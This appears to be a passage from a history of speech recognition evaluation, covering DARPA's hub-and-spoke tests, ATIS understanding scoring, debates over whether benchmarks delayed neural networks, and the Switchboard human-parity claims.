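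This arrangement settled an argument from the 1991 workshop, where John Makhoul had complained that the air travel tests left too many things uncontrolled to compare the recognisers. BBN wanted a fixed baseline, but SRI was reluctant to commit to one with too little training data.

Baseline error rates in Hub 1 ran from 11.7% to 19.0%. LIMSI, a French public laboratory with no ARPA funding, had the lowest, but its lead over a Cambridge University system was not significant. In Hub 2 a Cambridge system came first with 8.7%, and a Cambridge entry free to use any language model or training data reached 4.9%. Error rates on large vocabularies fell from more than 30% in the 1992 trial to 11.7%, but the trial had been rushed, and by 1993 the laboratories had far more training data. The leading system reached 6.6% on the 1995 business news test, but that test used different material again.

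The choice of speakers also affected the Hub 1 results. Three of the ten speakers had much higher error rates than the others. Those three spoke at 165 to 175 words a minute, and the other seven at 115 to 145. Pallett and colleagues wanted larger test sets, partly so that a few fast talkers would have less effect on the results. A statistical test that treats each sentence as separate evidence shows whether a difference between systems would probably hold for more sentences from the same ten people, but it provides weaker evidence about ten new people. NIST also compared systems speaker by speaker, but with ten speakers, the simplest of these tests counts a difference as significant only if one system wins on at least nine.

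The spokes were optional tests, each aimed at a particular difficulty. Some measured how well a system could adapt to a new speaker or subject, and others used poor microphones, background noise or spontaneous speech. A laboratory usually ran its system with and without the feature meant to deal with that difficulty.

| Condition | Laboratory | WER, standard system | WER, adjusted system |
|---|---|---|---|
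| Non-native speakers, who first read 40 sentences | BBN | 32.0% | 14.5% |
| Unfamiliar microphones | Carnegie Mellon | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Telephone handset | BBN | 29.3% | 12.5% |
| Journalists dictating in their own words | BBN | 24.7% | 19.1% |

The standard BBN system in the last row had an error rate of 14.2% on Hub 1, so having people compose their sentences instead of reading them raised the rate by about three-quarters. Conditions like these were closer to what customers would encounter, but few laboratories tested systems under them. Nine organisations entered Hub 1, while five of the eight spokes that ran had only one participant, with no others to compare it with.

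The low error rates that people remembered came from the hub tests, where speakers read carefully into good microphones. Products could not easily match them. Lippmann wrote in 1997 that vocabularies had passed 65,000 words and recognisers ran in nearly real time, yet commercial systems had succeeded only in a few constrained applications.

### Why it worked, and the first-grade objection

One of the three reasons Liberman gives for the method's success is that funders could see progress, because a falling error rate on withheld test data is hard to fake and easy for an official to understand. This made it easier for DARPA to resume funding speech research and to keep funding it.

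The second reason is that researchers could measure their own progress just as easily. Teams that had disliked the idea of regular official tests were soon testing themselves every hour. With shared data and a free scoring program, anyone could try a change on the development recordings overnight or over lunch and keep it if it helped. The gains were often small. In 1991 Lincoln Laboratory reported that a "very simple improved duration model", which represented how long sounds last, had cut its errors by about 10%. Seven successive improvements of that size would more than halve an error rate. Later critics argued that working this way kept researchers from trying methods that start out worse.

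Liberman's third reason is that groups joined without being paid. They wanted the data, a score they could compare with everyone else's, and a place at the workshop. Only Carnegie Mellon and BBN took part in March 1987. By early 1989, Lincoln Laboratory and SRI had joined, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was expecting another MIT group and AT&T (Pallett, 1989). The 1993 tests included volunteers from Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. ARPA did not fund their work, but its contractors could study their methods, including those of the French laboratory that had come first in Hub 1.

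Some researchers did not enjoy the method. Liberman reports that Schwartz compared it to being back in first grade, where you are told exactly what to do and then tested on it again and again. A researcher who thought the field was working on the wrong problem had little to gain from a better score. Liberman replies that the method worked.

The comparison with first grade also leaves out how much the laboratories decided about their own tests. They negotiated the size of the first test, contributed the code for the scoring program and helped design the hubs and spokes. Schwartz himself had advised on how to line up transcripts for scoring, and in 1991 he defended Resource Management when Murveit doubted that it had much left to offer.

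Liberman's reply is harder to assess. Error rates fell quickly, but computers also became faster and training data more plentiful in the same years, and nobody ran a similar programme without common tests for comparison. There is stronger evidence that common tests helped researchers compare methods and learn from each other. In 1976 researchers could not tell whether Harpy's design was better than HWIM's or its task was just easier. In 1991 HMMs were beating segment models on the same 300 sentences, and researchers could ask the winners at the workshop how they had done it.

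## Air travel questions, 1990–1994: testing understanding

An accurate transcript does little to help someone book a flight unless the computer can also work out what they want. In DARPA's 1976 tests of understanding, most teams used their own databases. When DARPA returned to the problem in 1990, it gave every laboratory the same database, the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), which listed flights, fares, aircraft and meals. Speakers could phrase their questions however they liked.

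To collect questions, researchers gave volunteers travel problems to solve and recorded them talking to the system. In many sessions a hidden person, the "wizard", did some of the computer's work. The instructions in Linguistic Data Consortium (1991) allowed an experimenter either to admit to typing in what the volunteer said or to say that the speech recognition was very good. Texas Instruments collected the data for the first two rounds, and then five laboratories shared the job. Lynette Hirschman of MIT chaired their working group. *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding* (Hirschman, Bates and colleagues, 1993) reports almost 14,000 utterances from 438 speakers.

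*Developing an Evaluation Methodology for Spoken Language Systems* (Bates, Boisen and Makhoul, 1990) explains why understanding is harder to score than transcription. A tester can score a transcript by knowing which words the speaker said, but scoring understanding requires deciding what form the output should take, which output is right, and how to compare a system's output with it. Researchers had no agreed way of writing down what a sentence means, but they could agree on what a database should return. They therefore scored the retrieved data and assumed that a system with the right answer had understood the question.

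This limited the questions they could use. The first test, in June 1990, had 90 questions from four speakers. Each question had to make sense by itself and have a single answer in the database, which ruled out follow-ups such as "Which of those flights are non-stop?" Of the 90 questions, 23 asked what a code or abbreviation meant, because users saw database entries such as "L" for lunch. Later rounds also scored questions that depended on earlier ones. Even so, 328 of the 1,002 utterances in the November 1992 test had no answer that NIST could score.

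### Reference answers and the rulebook

Suppose someone asks when the day's first flight from San Francisco to Atlanta leaves. One system might return only the time, while another adds the airline and flight number, and both would be right. Annotators therefore wrote a reference answer containing only the information needed, and the scoring program ignored anything extra.

Systems could exploit this by printing too much. *A Practical Methodology for the Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems* (Boisen and Bates, 1992) gives the example of a row of data showing that American Airlines flight 152 leaves Boston at 9:20, reaches Chicago at 10:15 and serves a snack. That row would have been a correct answer to both "When does American Airlines flight 152 leave?" and "Does the 9:20 flight to Chicago serve meals?" A system that always printed everything about a flight still had to find the right flight,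 but it didn't have to work out what the user wanted to know about it.

At the February 1991 workshop, some participants worried that laboratories were doing this. To prevent it, two SRI researchers wrote a procedure that derived a maximal answer from each minimal one, according to *DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues, 1992). A system's answer now had to contain everything in the minimal answer and nothing outside the maximal one. For a question about an arrival time, the minimal answer contained the flight's identifier and the time. The maximal answer added the airline and flight number, but not meals or fares.

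The scoring program also had to allow for different layouts. It tried every way of matching the columns in the reference answer to columns in the system's answer, dropped the remaining columns, removed duplicate rows and checked whether the two sets of rows were the same. For a question about the types of aircraft, for instance, the reference answer listed "jet" once. A system that also gave the names of the aircraft would have one row for Concorde and another for the Airbus, both marked "jet". The program would drop the names and remove the duplicate row, and the answer would match the reference.

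None of this helps if people disagree about what the question means. "Flights between Boston and Dallas" could cover one direction or both. The laboratories settled such points in a shared rulebook, the Principles of Interpretation. Bates and colleagues print an early version, which includes these rules:

| Expression | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| Flights "between" X and Y | Flights from X to Y |
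| The "cheapest fare" | One-way fares are included in the comparison |
| Flights "with meals" | A snack counts as a meal |
| A flight's "stops" | The final stop counts too |
| A "family fare" | The same as an excursion fare |
| A city "near" an airport | The airport serves that city |

Later versions of the rulebook also covered phrases such as "mid-afternoon" and "red-eye flight". It had about 60 rules by 1992. A year later it ran to some ten pages, drew on about 10,000 utterances and was growing more slowly. Hirschman and colleagues thought it remarkable that such a short document was enough. But the rules did not always capture what a speaker meant. The 1994 version, the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Interpreting ATIS Queries re the Database*, let annotators accept an additional reading if the strict one was clearly not what the speaker had intended.

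Disputes about the rules caused a fairly small share of the scoring problems. In the February 1992 round, NIST and SRI's annotators changed the reference material for 125 utterances, about 13% of the test, after laboratories had seen their preliminary scores. Only 20 of the changes came from disagreements over the rules or the use of context. The rest involved faulty software, annotators' mistakes and bad transcripts.

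### What a wrong answer costs

A system could also decline to answer. The laboratories assumed that this was less serious than answering wrongly, since a traveller who gets no answer can ask again, while one who gets a wrong answer may believe it. In 1992 the main score was therefore the weighted error:

weighted error = 2 × percentage of wrong answers + percentage of refusals

A system that gets 80% of questions right and 20% wrong has a weighted error of 40%. One that gets 75% right and 5% wrong and does not answer the other 20% has a weighted error of 30%, so it scores better despite answering fewer questions correctly.

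Under the formula, a system scores better on average by refusing to answer whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. If its answer has probability *p* of being right, answering carries an average penalty of 2 × (1 − *p*) and refusing carries a penalty of 1, so answering is better only if *p* is above one half. Developers therefore had a reason to build systems that could estimate their own reliability.

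The February 1992 results show how much the weighting mattered. Given typed transcripts of 687 questions, Carnegie Mellon's system answered 582 correctly and 102 incorrectly, and refused 3. SRI's system answered 533 correctly and 60 incorrectly, and refused 94. Their weighted errors were almost the same, at 30.1% and 31.1%. If wrong answers and refusals had counted equally, Carnegie Mellon's error would have been 15.3% and SRI's 22.4%.

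Whether a wrong answer is really twice as bad as a refusal depends on how easily users notice it. Hirschman and colleagues cite an experiment with one system in which people spotted 90% of its errors before asking their next question. The other 10% wasted several exchanges. The experimenters estimated that a wrong answer was only about 1.25 times as bad as a refusal. At that ratio, a system should answer whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. But the estimate comes from a single system, and people booking real trips might lose more from an unnoticed error than volunteers solving practice problems.

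The weighted error could also exceed 100%, the score for a system that answered no questions. In November 1992, one unfinished Canadian system scored exactly 100% on the speech test, and the same laboratory's system scored 101.5% on the text test.

ARPA's programme manager dropped the double penalty for wrong answers in 1993, so they counted the same as refusals. A guess could no longer score worse than a refusal, and would sometimes score better. Pallett and colleagues report that most developers appeared to change their strategies, and that systems made little use of the "No Answer" response that year. The exceptions were mainly volunteer laboratories, which kept using it although it no longer helped their scores.

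### Error rates

Each round had three tests. One scored transcription, one scored answers to questions supplied as text, and one scored answers to the same questions supplied as speech. Comparing the last two shows how much recognition errors worsened the answers. The table gives the best score on each test for questions that NIST could score. These scores did not always come from the same laboratory.

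| | February 1992 | November 1992 | Late 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 6.2% | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| Text, weighted error | 30.1% | 12.3% | – |
| Speech, weighted error | 43.7% | 21.6% | – |
| Text, wrong or refused | 15.3% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| Speech, wrong or refused | – | 11.0% | 13.2% |

*Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1993) reports that in November 1992 even the best recogniser got at least one word wrong in a quarter of the questions. The best complete system failed on only 11% of the questions. Many recognition errors therefore cannot have affected the answer.

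The test became harder in 1993, and understanding seems to have got worse. The database had grown from 11 cities to 46, and from 765 flights to 23,457. Questions that depended on earlier ones rose from 25% to 34% of all utterances. Pallett and colleagues thought this might be partly because the longer rulebook covered questions that NIST would previously have left out. The best error rate for speech fell from 10.2% to 8.9% on questions that made sense alone, but rose from 12.5% to 17.5% on those that depended on context.

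Scores also varied with who collected the questions. In November 1992 Carnegie Mellon's speech system had a weighted error of 3.9% on the questions SRI had collected and 37.1% on AT&T's. Speakers in the AT&T recordings hesitated and corrected themselves more often. In an earlier collection, AT&T's volunteers had used only a telephone, with no screen to show them the flights.

### What recorded questions could not test

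To do well, a system had to follow the rulebook as well as understand ordinary English. Developers had to program in that a snack was a meal and that flights "between" two cities ran in one direction. Two Canadian laboratories joined in November 1992, and their best weighted error on text was about 50%, while every DARPA contractor had a system below 25%. Unfamiliar rules may have made the tests harder for newcomers, but they were probably not the main reason for the gap, since Paramax had taken part before and still scored 56%. NIST suggested that volunteers might have put in less effort.

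In February 1992, the scoring program had also marked 20 of Paramax's text answers as false because of a known limitation, which added almost six percentage points to the laboratory's weighted error. NIST said the flaw affected Paramax about ten times as much as any other laboratory and declined to change the program to suit Paramax's "unusual responses". A laboratory could therefore improve its score by changing the form of its answers, even if its system understood no more questions.

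Comparing database output could also hide misunderstandings. Hirschman and colleagues describe a system that mistakes "Tuesday" for "Wednesday". A user who sees Wednesday's flights will think the answer is wrong, but if all the flights run daily, the scoring program will mark it correct. There was also no category for partly correct answers, so an answer that was useful but not quite right earned no credit. Speed did not affect the score either.

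The biggest problem was that the test handled conversation badly. If a customer asks for a flight to Denver, a travel agent will ask where the customer is leaving from. The ATIS test counted such a question as an error because only data from the database could be correct. If the customer replied "Boston", the reply could not be scored because it made sense only as an answer to the system's question. Hirschman and colleagues wrote that the method "actively discourages" experiments with systems that ask questions, though they expected many real applications to need such systems.

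This problem came from using recordings, which fix the user's side of the conversation in advance, so a better scoring program could not have solved it. Each volunteer had been responding to the system running that day. If that system made a mistake, the volunteer might repeat the question or correct the error, and every system in the later test had to process the correction even if it would not have made the mistake. There was also nobody to answer questions from the systems being tested, even good ones.

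In October 1992 the working group tried testing with live users. Five laboratories took part, four with spoken systems and Paramax with a typed one. Each recruited eight people to solve four travel problems apiece. The researchers recorded how long people took and whether they found a correct solution, and used a questionnaire to measure their satisfaction. Evaluators then reviewed a log of each session. They could mark an answer partly correct and give a system credit for asking an appropriate question. Any two evaluators agreed about 90% of the time.

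The results did not allow a fair comparison of the systems. Each laboratory had tested its own system on its own volunteers, so a good result could have come from the system or from the volunteers. No system could handle some of the travel problems. Some volunteers gave up or did not follow the instructions, which made completion times hard to interpret. Even the number of questions per problem was ambiguous, since a person might ask many questions out of frustration or enjoyment. The group considered bringing all the systems to one place and having the same people try several of them, but every laboratory would have had to move its software to a common computer, and the order in which people used the systems could have affected the results.

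Recorded questions avoided these difficulties. Every system received the same input, laboratories could rerun the questions as often as they liked during development, and a program scored the answers. Boisen and Bates admitted that a system might get the right answer for the wrong reason, but considered the method adequate for the time because more precise ones cost much more. That is a reasonable defence of using the tests to compare how well systems interpreted individual questions, but a weaker reason to believe that the best-scoring system would serve travellers best.

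Hirschman's group had wanted to examine this by scoring the live sessions with both the evaluators' judgements and the official program. It could not, because several laboratories by then had one system for users and another for the test, and the systems the volunteers used could not produce answers in the form the scoring program required.

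## Neural networks, 1989–2012: did the tests delay a better method?

By the mid-1990s speech researchers had spent almost a decade lowering word error rates on shared tests, and some of them thought this was holding the field back. Hervé Bourlard argued in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (1995) that pursuing only methods that reduce errors often suppresses innovation. He then wrote a longer version with Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan, which the journal *Speech Communication* published in 1996.

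They reasoned that a new method starts without the years of tuning that the leading methods have had, so almost any method that is different enough will raise the error rate at first. A laboratory that keeps only changes that lower the error rate will therefore drop the new method. In mathematical terms, the field has settled in a local minimum, a point where the error rate is lower than at any point nearby but not necessarily the lowest possible.

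Searching for the lowest error rate can be like looking for the lowest ground in hilly country in thick fog. A walker who can feel only the slope underfoot, and who steps only downhill, will reach the bottom of the nearest valley and stay there. A much deeper valley may lie beyond the next ridge, but the walker would have to climb to reach it.

Some invented figures show how yearly tests could delay a better method. Suppose the established method has an error rate of 10% and makes 2% fewer errors each year. A new method starts at 15% but makes 10% fewer errors each year, because nobody has yet made the easy improvements. The new method would lose the first five annual tests and win the sixth, with an error rate of 8.9% against 9.0%. A sponsor who looked only at the scores would probably have stopped paying for it by then.

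Bourlard said he knew of cases in which a change that raised the error rate, once to 130%, had led to a better recogniser. Morgan, Zhu and colleagues later gave one reason for this in *Pushing the Envelope—Aside* (2005). HMMs and the standard way of representing sound for them had developed together and suited each other. A laboratory with a better representation had to test it in an HMM designed for the old one, which could raise the error rate.

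This argument is hard to act on, though. In the 1991 tests, Boston University's segment models made more than twice as many errors as the best HMMs. A sponsor could not tell from the score whether the segment models needed five more years of work or were simply worse. Most methods that start out behind presumably stay behind. The critics were also arguing partly for their own research, since Bourlard and Morgan had proposed a hybrid of HMMs and neural networks in *Connectionist Speech Recognition* (1994).

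### How the hybrids worked

A standard recogniser cut the sound into overlapping frames, each 20 to 30 milliseconds long and starting about 10 milliseconds after the one before. It turned each frame into a short list of numbers describing how the energy was spread over the frequencies. Each state of the HMM had a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell curves fitted to the frames that the state had produced in the training data. These curves gave the probability that the state would produce a new frame.

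The hybrid kept the HMM but replaced the bell curves with a neural network. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. The hybrid's network took in several neighbouring frames at once and estimated how likely each state was, given those frames.

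An HMM needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state. The hybrid got it, up to a constant that is the same for every state, by dividing the network's estimate by how common the state was in the training data:

P(sound | state) ∝ P(state | sound) ÷ P(state)

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.30 to a state of the sound "s" and 0.20 to a state of "z", and these states make up 6% and 2% of the training frames. The scores are 0.30 ÷ 0.06 = 5 and 0.20 ÷ 0.02 = 10, so the audio is better evidence for "z". Without the division, the recogniser would favour common sounds twice, because it also accounts for how common each word is.

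There was good reason to expect networks to do better. Hinton, Deng and colleagues point out in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012) that a speaker's tongue, lips and vocal cords can move in only a limited number of ways, so possible speech sounds form a fairly simple shape within a huge space of numbers. Bell curves describe such shapes inefficiently. For instance, a few numbers can define the surface of a sphere, but covering that surface takes a great many bell curves.

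But in the 1990s the networks had only one layer of units (a "hidden layer") between input and output. Hinton and colleagues say the gains from these networks were too small to seriously challenge the standard method, and that the hardware and training methods of the time were not adequate for training networks with more layers on large amounts of data. The main practical use of neural networks was to supply extra inputs to ordinary HMM systems.

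The hybrids' developers did take part in DARPA's programmes. *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, which Morgan, Ellis and colleagues presented at one of the agency's workshops, described a hybrid for transcribing broadcast news. The government also funded the critics. In 1996 the Department of Defense and a joint grant from ARPA and the National Science Foundation supported Hermansky's work on alternatives to the standard description of sound.

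### Replies and unpublished failures

*Speech Communication* printed several replies with the 1996 paper, including one by Frederick Jelinek, the leading advocate of statistical methods. Jelinek was known for remarking that airplanes don't flap their wings, meaning that a machine need not copy nature. In his reply, he added that airplanes do have wings, and agreed with the critics that researchers should try to use what they knew about hearing and speech production. That agreement does not settle whether the tests were keeping good ideas out.

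The critics blamed researchers as well as sponsors. In *Show What You Know*, Hermansky and Morgan (2003) observed that speech papers almost always tested the hypothesis that "the performance of the system improves", and that researchers seldom published when it did not. As reviewers and editors, the two had rarely seen a paper that reported only a failure, so they suspected that authors were censoring themselves.

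Hermansky and Morgan thought that publishing only improvements threw away half of the information. If an idea fails in five laboratories and none of them publishes the result, a sixth will try it too. Papers that report a gain also seldom show the conditions under which it disappears, so they wanted researchers to test each method until it failed. They conceded that bad results deserve some suspicion, because a programming mistake is more likely to raise the error rate than to lower it. They proposed that journals judge a paper by the importance of its question and the skill of the work, whether the error rate rose or fell.

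This would have reduced the problem without abolishing the tests. A laboratory could have published a promising method despite its poor score, and others could have helped improve it. But this would not have helped researchers whose sponsors wanted better scores by the next round.

### DARPA funds the critics

DARPA did pay for work of this kind. From mid-2002, its EARS programme on transcribing conversations and broadcasts had a "Novel Approaches" component. All three researchers who wrote the 1996 paper worked on it, as did George Doddington, who had compared commercial recognisers in 1981 and since worked for DARPA and NIST.

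Standard recognisers analysed only a few hundredths of a second of sound at a time. The team trained neural networks on longer stretches, up to half a second, and used the networks' output as extra input to SRI's HMM system. The table gives the results Morgan and colleagues report for telephone conversations.

| Training speech | Test recordings | WER without the new inputs | Reduction in errors |
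|---|---|---|---|
| 23 hours | 2001, part | 43.8% | 10.5% |
| 64 hours | 2001 | 39.1% | 10.0% |
| 200 hours, men only | 2001 | 30.8% | 7.1% |
| 2,000 hours | 2004 | 20.3% | 9.9% |

Improvements often shrink when researchers add them to a better system with more training data. This one continued to cut errors by roughly a tenth. On the 2004 NIST test recordings, it lowered the error rate from 20.3% to 18.3%. Morgan and colleagues wrote that, eight years after the 1996 paper, they were seeing gains on large tasks that they had seen only hints of on small ones.

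The result supports both sides. It took years of work outside the mainstream, as the critics had predicted. But the final step did not raise the error rate, because the team added the networks to the HMM system instead of replacing part of it. Laboratories that kept only changes that lowered their error rates could adopt neural networks in this form, and some did.

Training time also limited the team. The networks worked best when the researchers enlarged them along with the training data, so doubling the data roughly quadrupled the training time. At that rate, going from 23 hours of speech to 2,000 would take about 7,500 times as much computation. Morgan and colleagues called this a great burden for experimentation and used several shortcuts to avoid it, such as starting the training on a small part of the data.

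### The deep networks of 2009–2012

The networks that displaced Gaussian mixtures had many hidden layers, which is why researchers call them deep. Layers near the input can detect simple patterns, and later layers can combine these into more complex ones. But deep networks were difficult to train. If the weights started at badly chosen random values, the corrections could be far too large in some layers and far too small in others. A big network could also learn patterns that occurred by chance in its training recordings and did not hold for new speech.

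Hinton and colleagues describe a two-stage method that helped with both problems. The program first trained one layer at a time to model patterns in the sound, without any information about which words or states the sound represented. It then used the resulting weights as the starting point for ordinary training of the whole network. This second stage required a label showing which state each frame belonged to, so the new method depended on the older one, an existing HMM system with Gaussian mixtures, to supply the labels.

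Researchers tried the method on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences made with DARPA's support, where the task was to identify individual sounds. The next step was to recognise whole words from a large vocabulary. *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2011) reports testing a deep network on spoken searches from Microsoft's Bing. The network's share of perfectly transcribed searches was 5.8 percentage points higher than one standard system's and 9.2 points higher than another's.

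A "t" sounds different after "s" than before "r", so HMM systems had long used separate states for the same sound next to different neighbours, several thousand in all. An important change was that networks began to predict these states directly. Researchers had not tried this in earlier hybrids because they wrongly assumed that there were too many states for a network to model accurately.

A 2011 result on telephone conversations persuaded many people. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) trained a network on 309 hours of speech from Switchboard, a collection recorded in the early 1990s. The network had a word error rate of 18.5% on a standard test, compared with 27.4% for a system with Gaussian mixtures. The reduction was about a third, more than three times what Morgan's team had gained in 2004.

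The comparison was fair but did not include the best system available. Both recognisers went through each recording once and did not adapt to the speaker. Full-scale systems made several passes and adapted to each voice, and Seide and colleagues cite one with an error rate of around 17%. *Recent innovations in speech to text transcription* reports that this system, built jointly by SRI, Morgan's institute in Berkeley and the University of Washington, already used neural networks to supply some of its inputs. The new network did not beat the best HMM system, but it came close with a much simpler recogniser.

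The test was not blind either, because Microsoft's researchers scored their own system on recordings from a 2003 NIST round. Tuning to the test could explain a small gain under these conditions, but it is unlikely to explain a gain of a third. Other laboratories also got good results. In 2012 competing groups from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly reported results on five large-vocabulary tasks. Deep networks did well on all five and beat the previous best by a large margin on some.

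### Tests, data or computers?

Some researchers still blame the tests for the delay. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in language processing about how their field had changed. Older ones recalled DARPA giving out "patient money" with no required results. One attributed the change to Anthony Tether, who became the agency's director in 2001, and summed up his attitude as "show me the metrics". Some regretted that ideas which did not immediately score well got no funding, and blamed this for the decline of neural networks until 2011.

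Others in the study strongly disagreed. They said common tests had brought people together to exchange ideas and helped the field give up methods that researchers liked for their elegance but did not work well.

The dates do not fit the case against Tether very well. HMMs already led the tests in 1987, and Bourlard complained six years before Tether took over, so Tether cannot have caused the situation Bourlard complained about. The grant to Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan began about a year after Tether arrived. Under him DARPA did tie some contracts to pass marks, which may have discouraged other risky proposals. The interviews also took place two decades later, after neural networks had won, when people had more reason to mention a rejected neural network proposal than a rejected proposal for something that never worked.

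A shortage of training data may have held the hybrids back at the start of the 1990s, but probably not for all of the next twenty years. The 2011 result needed 309 hours of speech, and Morgan's team had 2,000 hours in 2004. Hermansky (1997), in *Speculations on knowledge versus data in ASR*, even thought that radio and television already offered almost unlimited transcribed speech for most purposes.

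Limited computing power explains more of the delay than the tests do. The Berkeley group had to build its own machines for neural networks, including a parallel computer called the Ring Array Processor and add-in boards with a custom chip. *ASR for TICSP* (Ellis, 1999) lists these machines among the group's main achievements. Few other laboratories could have built them. In 2004, training time was still a burden, even for networks much simpler than those of 2011. If one experiment takes weeks, a laboratory can try only a few designs a year, regardless of how much its sponsor cares about error rates.

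The tests also helped the new method once it worked. Researchers knew what a word error rate of 27% on telephone conversations meant and how much effort it usually took to reduce it by even one point. Those who had spent their careers on Gaussian mixtures could train a network on the same recordings and check the result. Four groups jointly endorsed the method about two years after its first large-vocabulary results. Without a shared test, its supporters might have spent much longer arguing over whether their task had been easier. Morgan himself co-wrote a review (Baker, Deng and colleagues, 2009) that calls the support of DARPA and other sponsors essential to the systems of the day.

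The tests probably caused some delay, but less than the shortage of computing power did. The delay that researchers could most plausibly have avoided came from the belief that a network could not handle thousands of states, which they could have questioned without more data. But a laboratory that expected a low score had little reason to use scarce computer time to test that belief, and this is the effect the critics described.

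Researchers could test part of this explanation by training a deep network on the same 309 hours, using only the training methods known in 1998 and the computation a well-funded laboratory could afford then. If the network clearly beat a Gaussian mixture system of that year, computing power would not have been the obstacle, and the case against the tests would be much stronger. If it lost, researchers could raise the computing budget year by year to see when deep networks would first have won. The time between that year and 2011 would be the delay that computing power cannot explain.

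Historians would then have to find out what happened during that time. DARPA's rejected proposals would show whether reviewers turned down neural networks because of their scores. Laboratories' records could show whether they tried deeper networks and gave up after a bad result, or never tried them because training would have taken too long. Historians could also compare speech recognition with other fields. Neural networks also broke through in image recognition in 2012, although DARPA's speech tests did not govern research in that field. This suggests that both fields needed faster computers first, but it does not rule out that tests caused delay, because image researchers had their own benchmarks.

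## Telephone conversations, 1992–2017: low error on the test, higher error in use

The deep network of 2011 became known for its results on Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations that John Godfrey and two colleagues introduced in 1992. Switchboard was the standard hard test of speech recognition for the next 25 years. In 2016 and 2017, Microsoft and IBM reported error rates on it close to those of professional transcribers. But in 2020 researchers ran three commercial recognisers on real customer-service calls and found about one error for every five or six words.

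To make the corpus, researchers connected pairs of strangers by telephone and gave each pair a topic. According to Lippmann, the speakers were at home or at work and used ordinary telephone lines. One early part of the corpus consists entirely of conversations about credit cards. The collection grew to about 2,400 conversations, or 240 hours of speech, from 543 people.

Court reporters and temporary employees typed the transcripts, including coughs, laughs and breaths. Linguists and speech scientists then checked more than 14,000 of the words. They listened repeatedly to both sides of each conversation, looked at the waveform and voted on difficult passages. They found an average error of 4%, which researchers quoted for the next twenty years as the human error rate on Switchboard.

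The speakers hesitated, broke off and began again, as in "I uh, I try to get maybe just one or two". Their words were about as predictable as those in read business news. Lippmann gives a perplexity of 80 to 150 for Switchboard and 45 to 160 for business news. The conversations were hard mostly because of the way people spoke. In Weintraub's experiment, recognisers made nearly twice as many errors on conversations as on the same words read aloud.

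NIST often tested recognisers on Switchboard together with CallHome, a corpus in which people telephone friends or relatives and talk about whatever they like. CallHome is harder because the speakers are more casual and share knowledge that an outsider lacks, and because a second person sometimes comes on the line.

### From 67% to 6%

The first error rates were very high. A recogniser that was among the best on *Wall Street Journal* sentences had an error rate of about 67% on the credit card conversations.

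| Date | System | Test recordings | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | HMM system | Switchboard, credit cards | About 67% |
| 1996 | HMM system | Switchboard | 43% |
| Autumn 1997 | Best in NIST's test | Newer Switchboard calls | 35.1% |
| Autumn 1997 | Best in NIST's test | CallHome | 53.7% |
| September 1998 | Cambridge University | NIST's test for that year | 39.5% |
| April 2002 | Cambridge University, best in NIST's test | NIST's test for that year | 23.9% |
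| 2015 | IBM | Switchboard part of NIST's 2000 test | 8.0% |
| September 2016 | Microsoft | Switchboard part of NIST's 2000 test | 6.2% |

The 1998 result comes from *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech*, the 2015 result from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015), and the 2016 result from *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). The rows do not form a single curve because the recordings changed. In the early 2000s, good systems typically had error rates of 20 to 30% on NIST's full tests. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) puts the mid-2000s plateau on Switchboard alone at around 15%. The rate started falling quickly again when deep neural networks replaced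 Gaussian mixtures.

The laboratories also had far more data by then. For a collection called Fisher, DARPA's contractors paid volunteers a modest amount to talk to a stranger by phone about one of several dozen topics, such as health or terrorism. IBM's 2017 system trained on 1,698 hours of Fisher, 262 hours of Switchboard and only 15 hours of CallHome.

NIST stopped supplying new tests of telephone conversations while the error rate was still high. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, the series last included them in October 2004 and turned to meetings the next year. Laboratories that wanted to report progress on telephone speech then had to score themselves, and many used a test that NIST had run in March 2000. That test had not stayed blind for long even in 2000, because BBN and AT&T submitted debugged runs within a week of the first published results, according to the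 release notes of NIST (2000).

### The human-parity announcements

In 2016, Microsoft announced that its recogniser had caught up with people. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that the recogniser had a slightly lower error rate than professional transcribers on both parts of the 2000 test. IBM had its own transcribers try the same recordings. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reported that IBM's recogniser had a lower error rate than Microsoft's, but that IBM's transcribers also had a much lower error rate than Microsoft's transcribers, and concluded that machines had not reached parity. In August 2017, Microsoft reported a further improvement.

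| Report | Machine, Switchboard | Human, Switchboard | Machine, CallHome | Human, CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2016 (revised February 2017) | 5.8% | 5.9% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| IBM, March 2017 | 5.5% | 5.1% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft, August 2017 | 5.1% | – | – | – |

The two companies measured human performance very differently. Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of speech to a transcription vendor each week, and one week it added the NIST recordings without comment. One person typed a transcript and another listened to correct it. Both heard short stretches from one side of the call, as the recogniser did. The researchers then adjusted the transcripts by trial and error to match NIST's conventions. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, admit that this adjustment was effectively cheating in the transcribers'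 favour.

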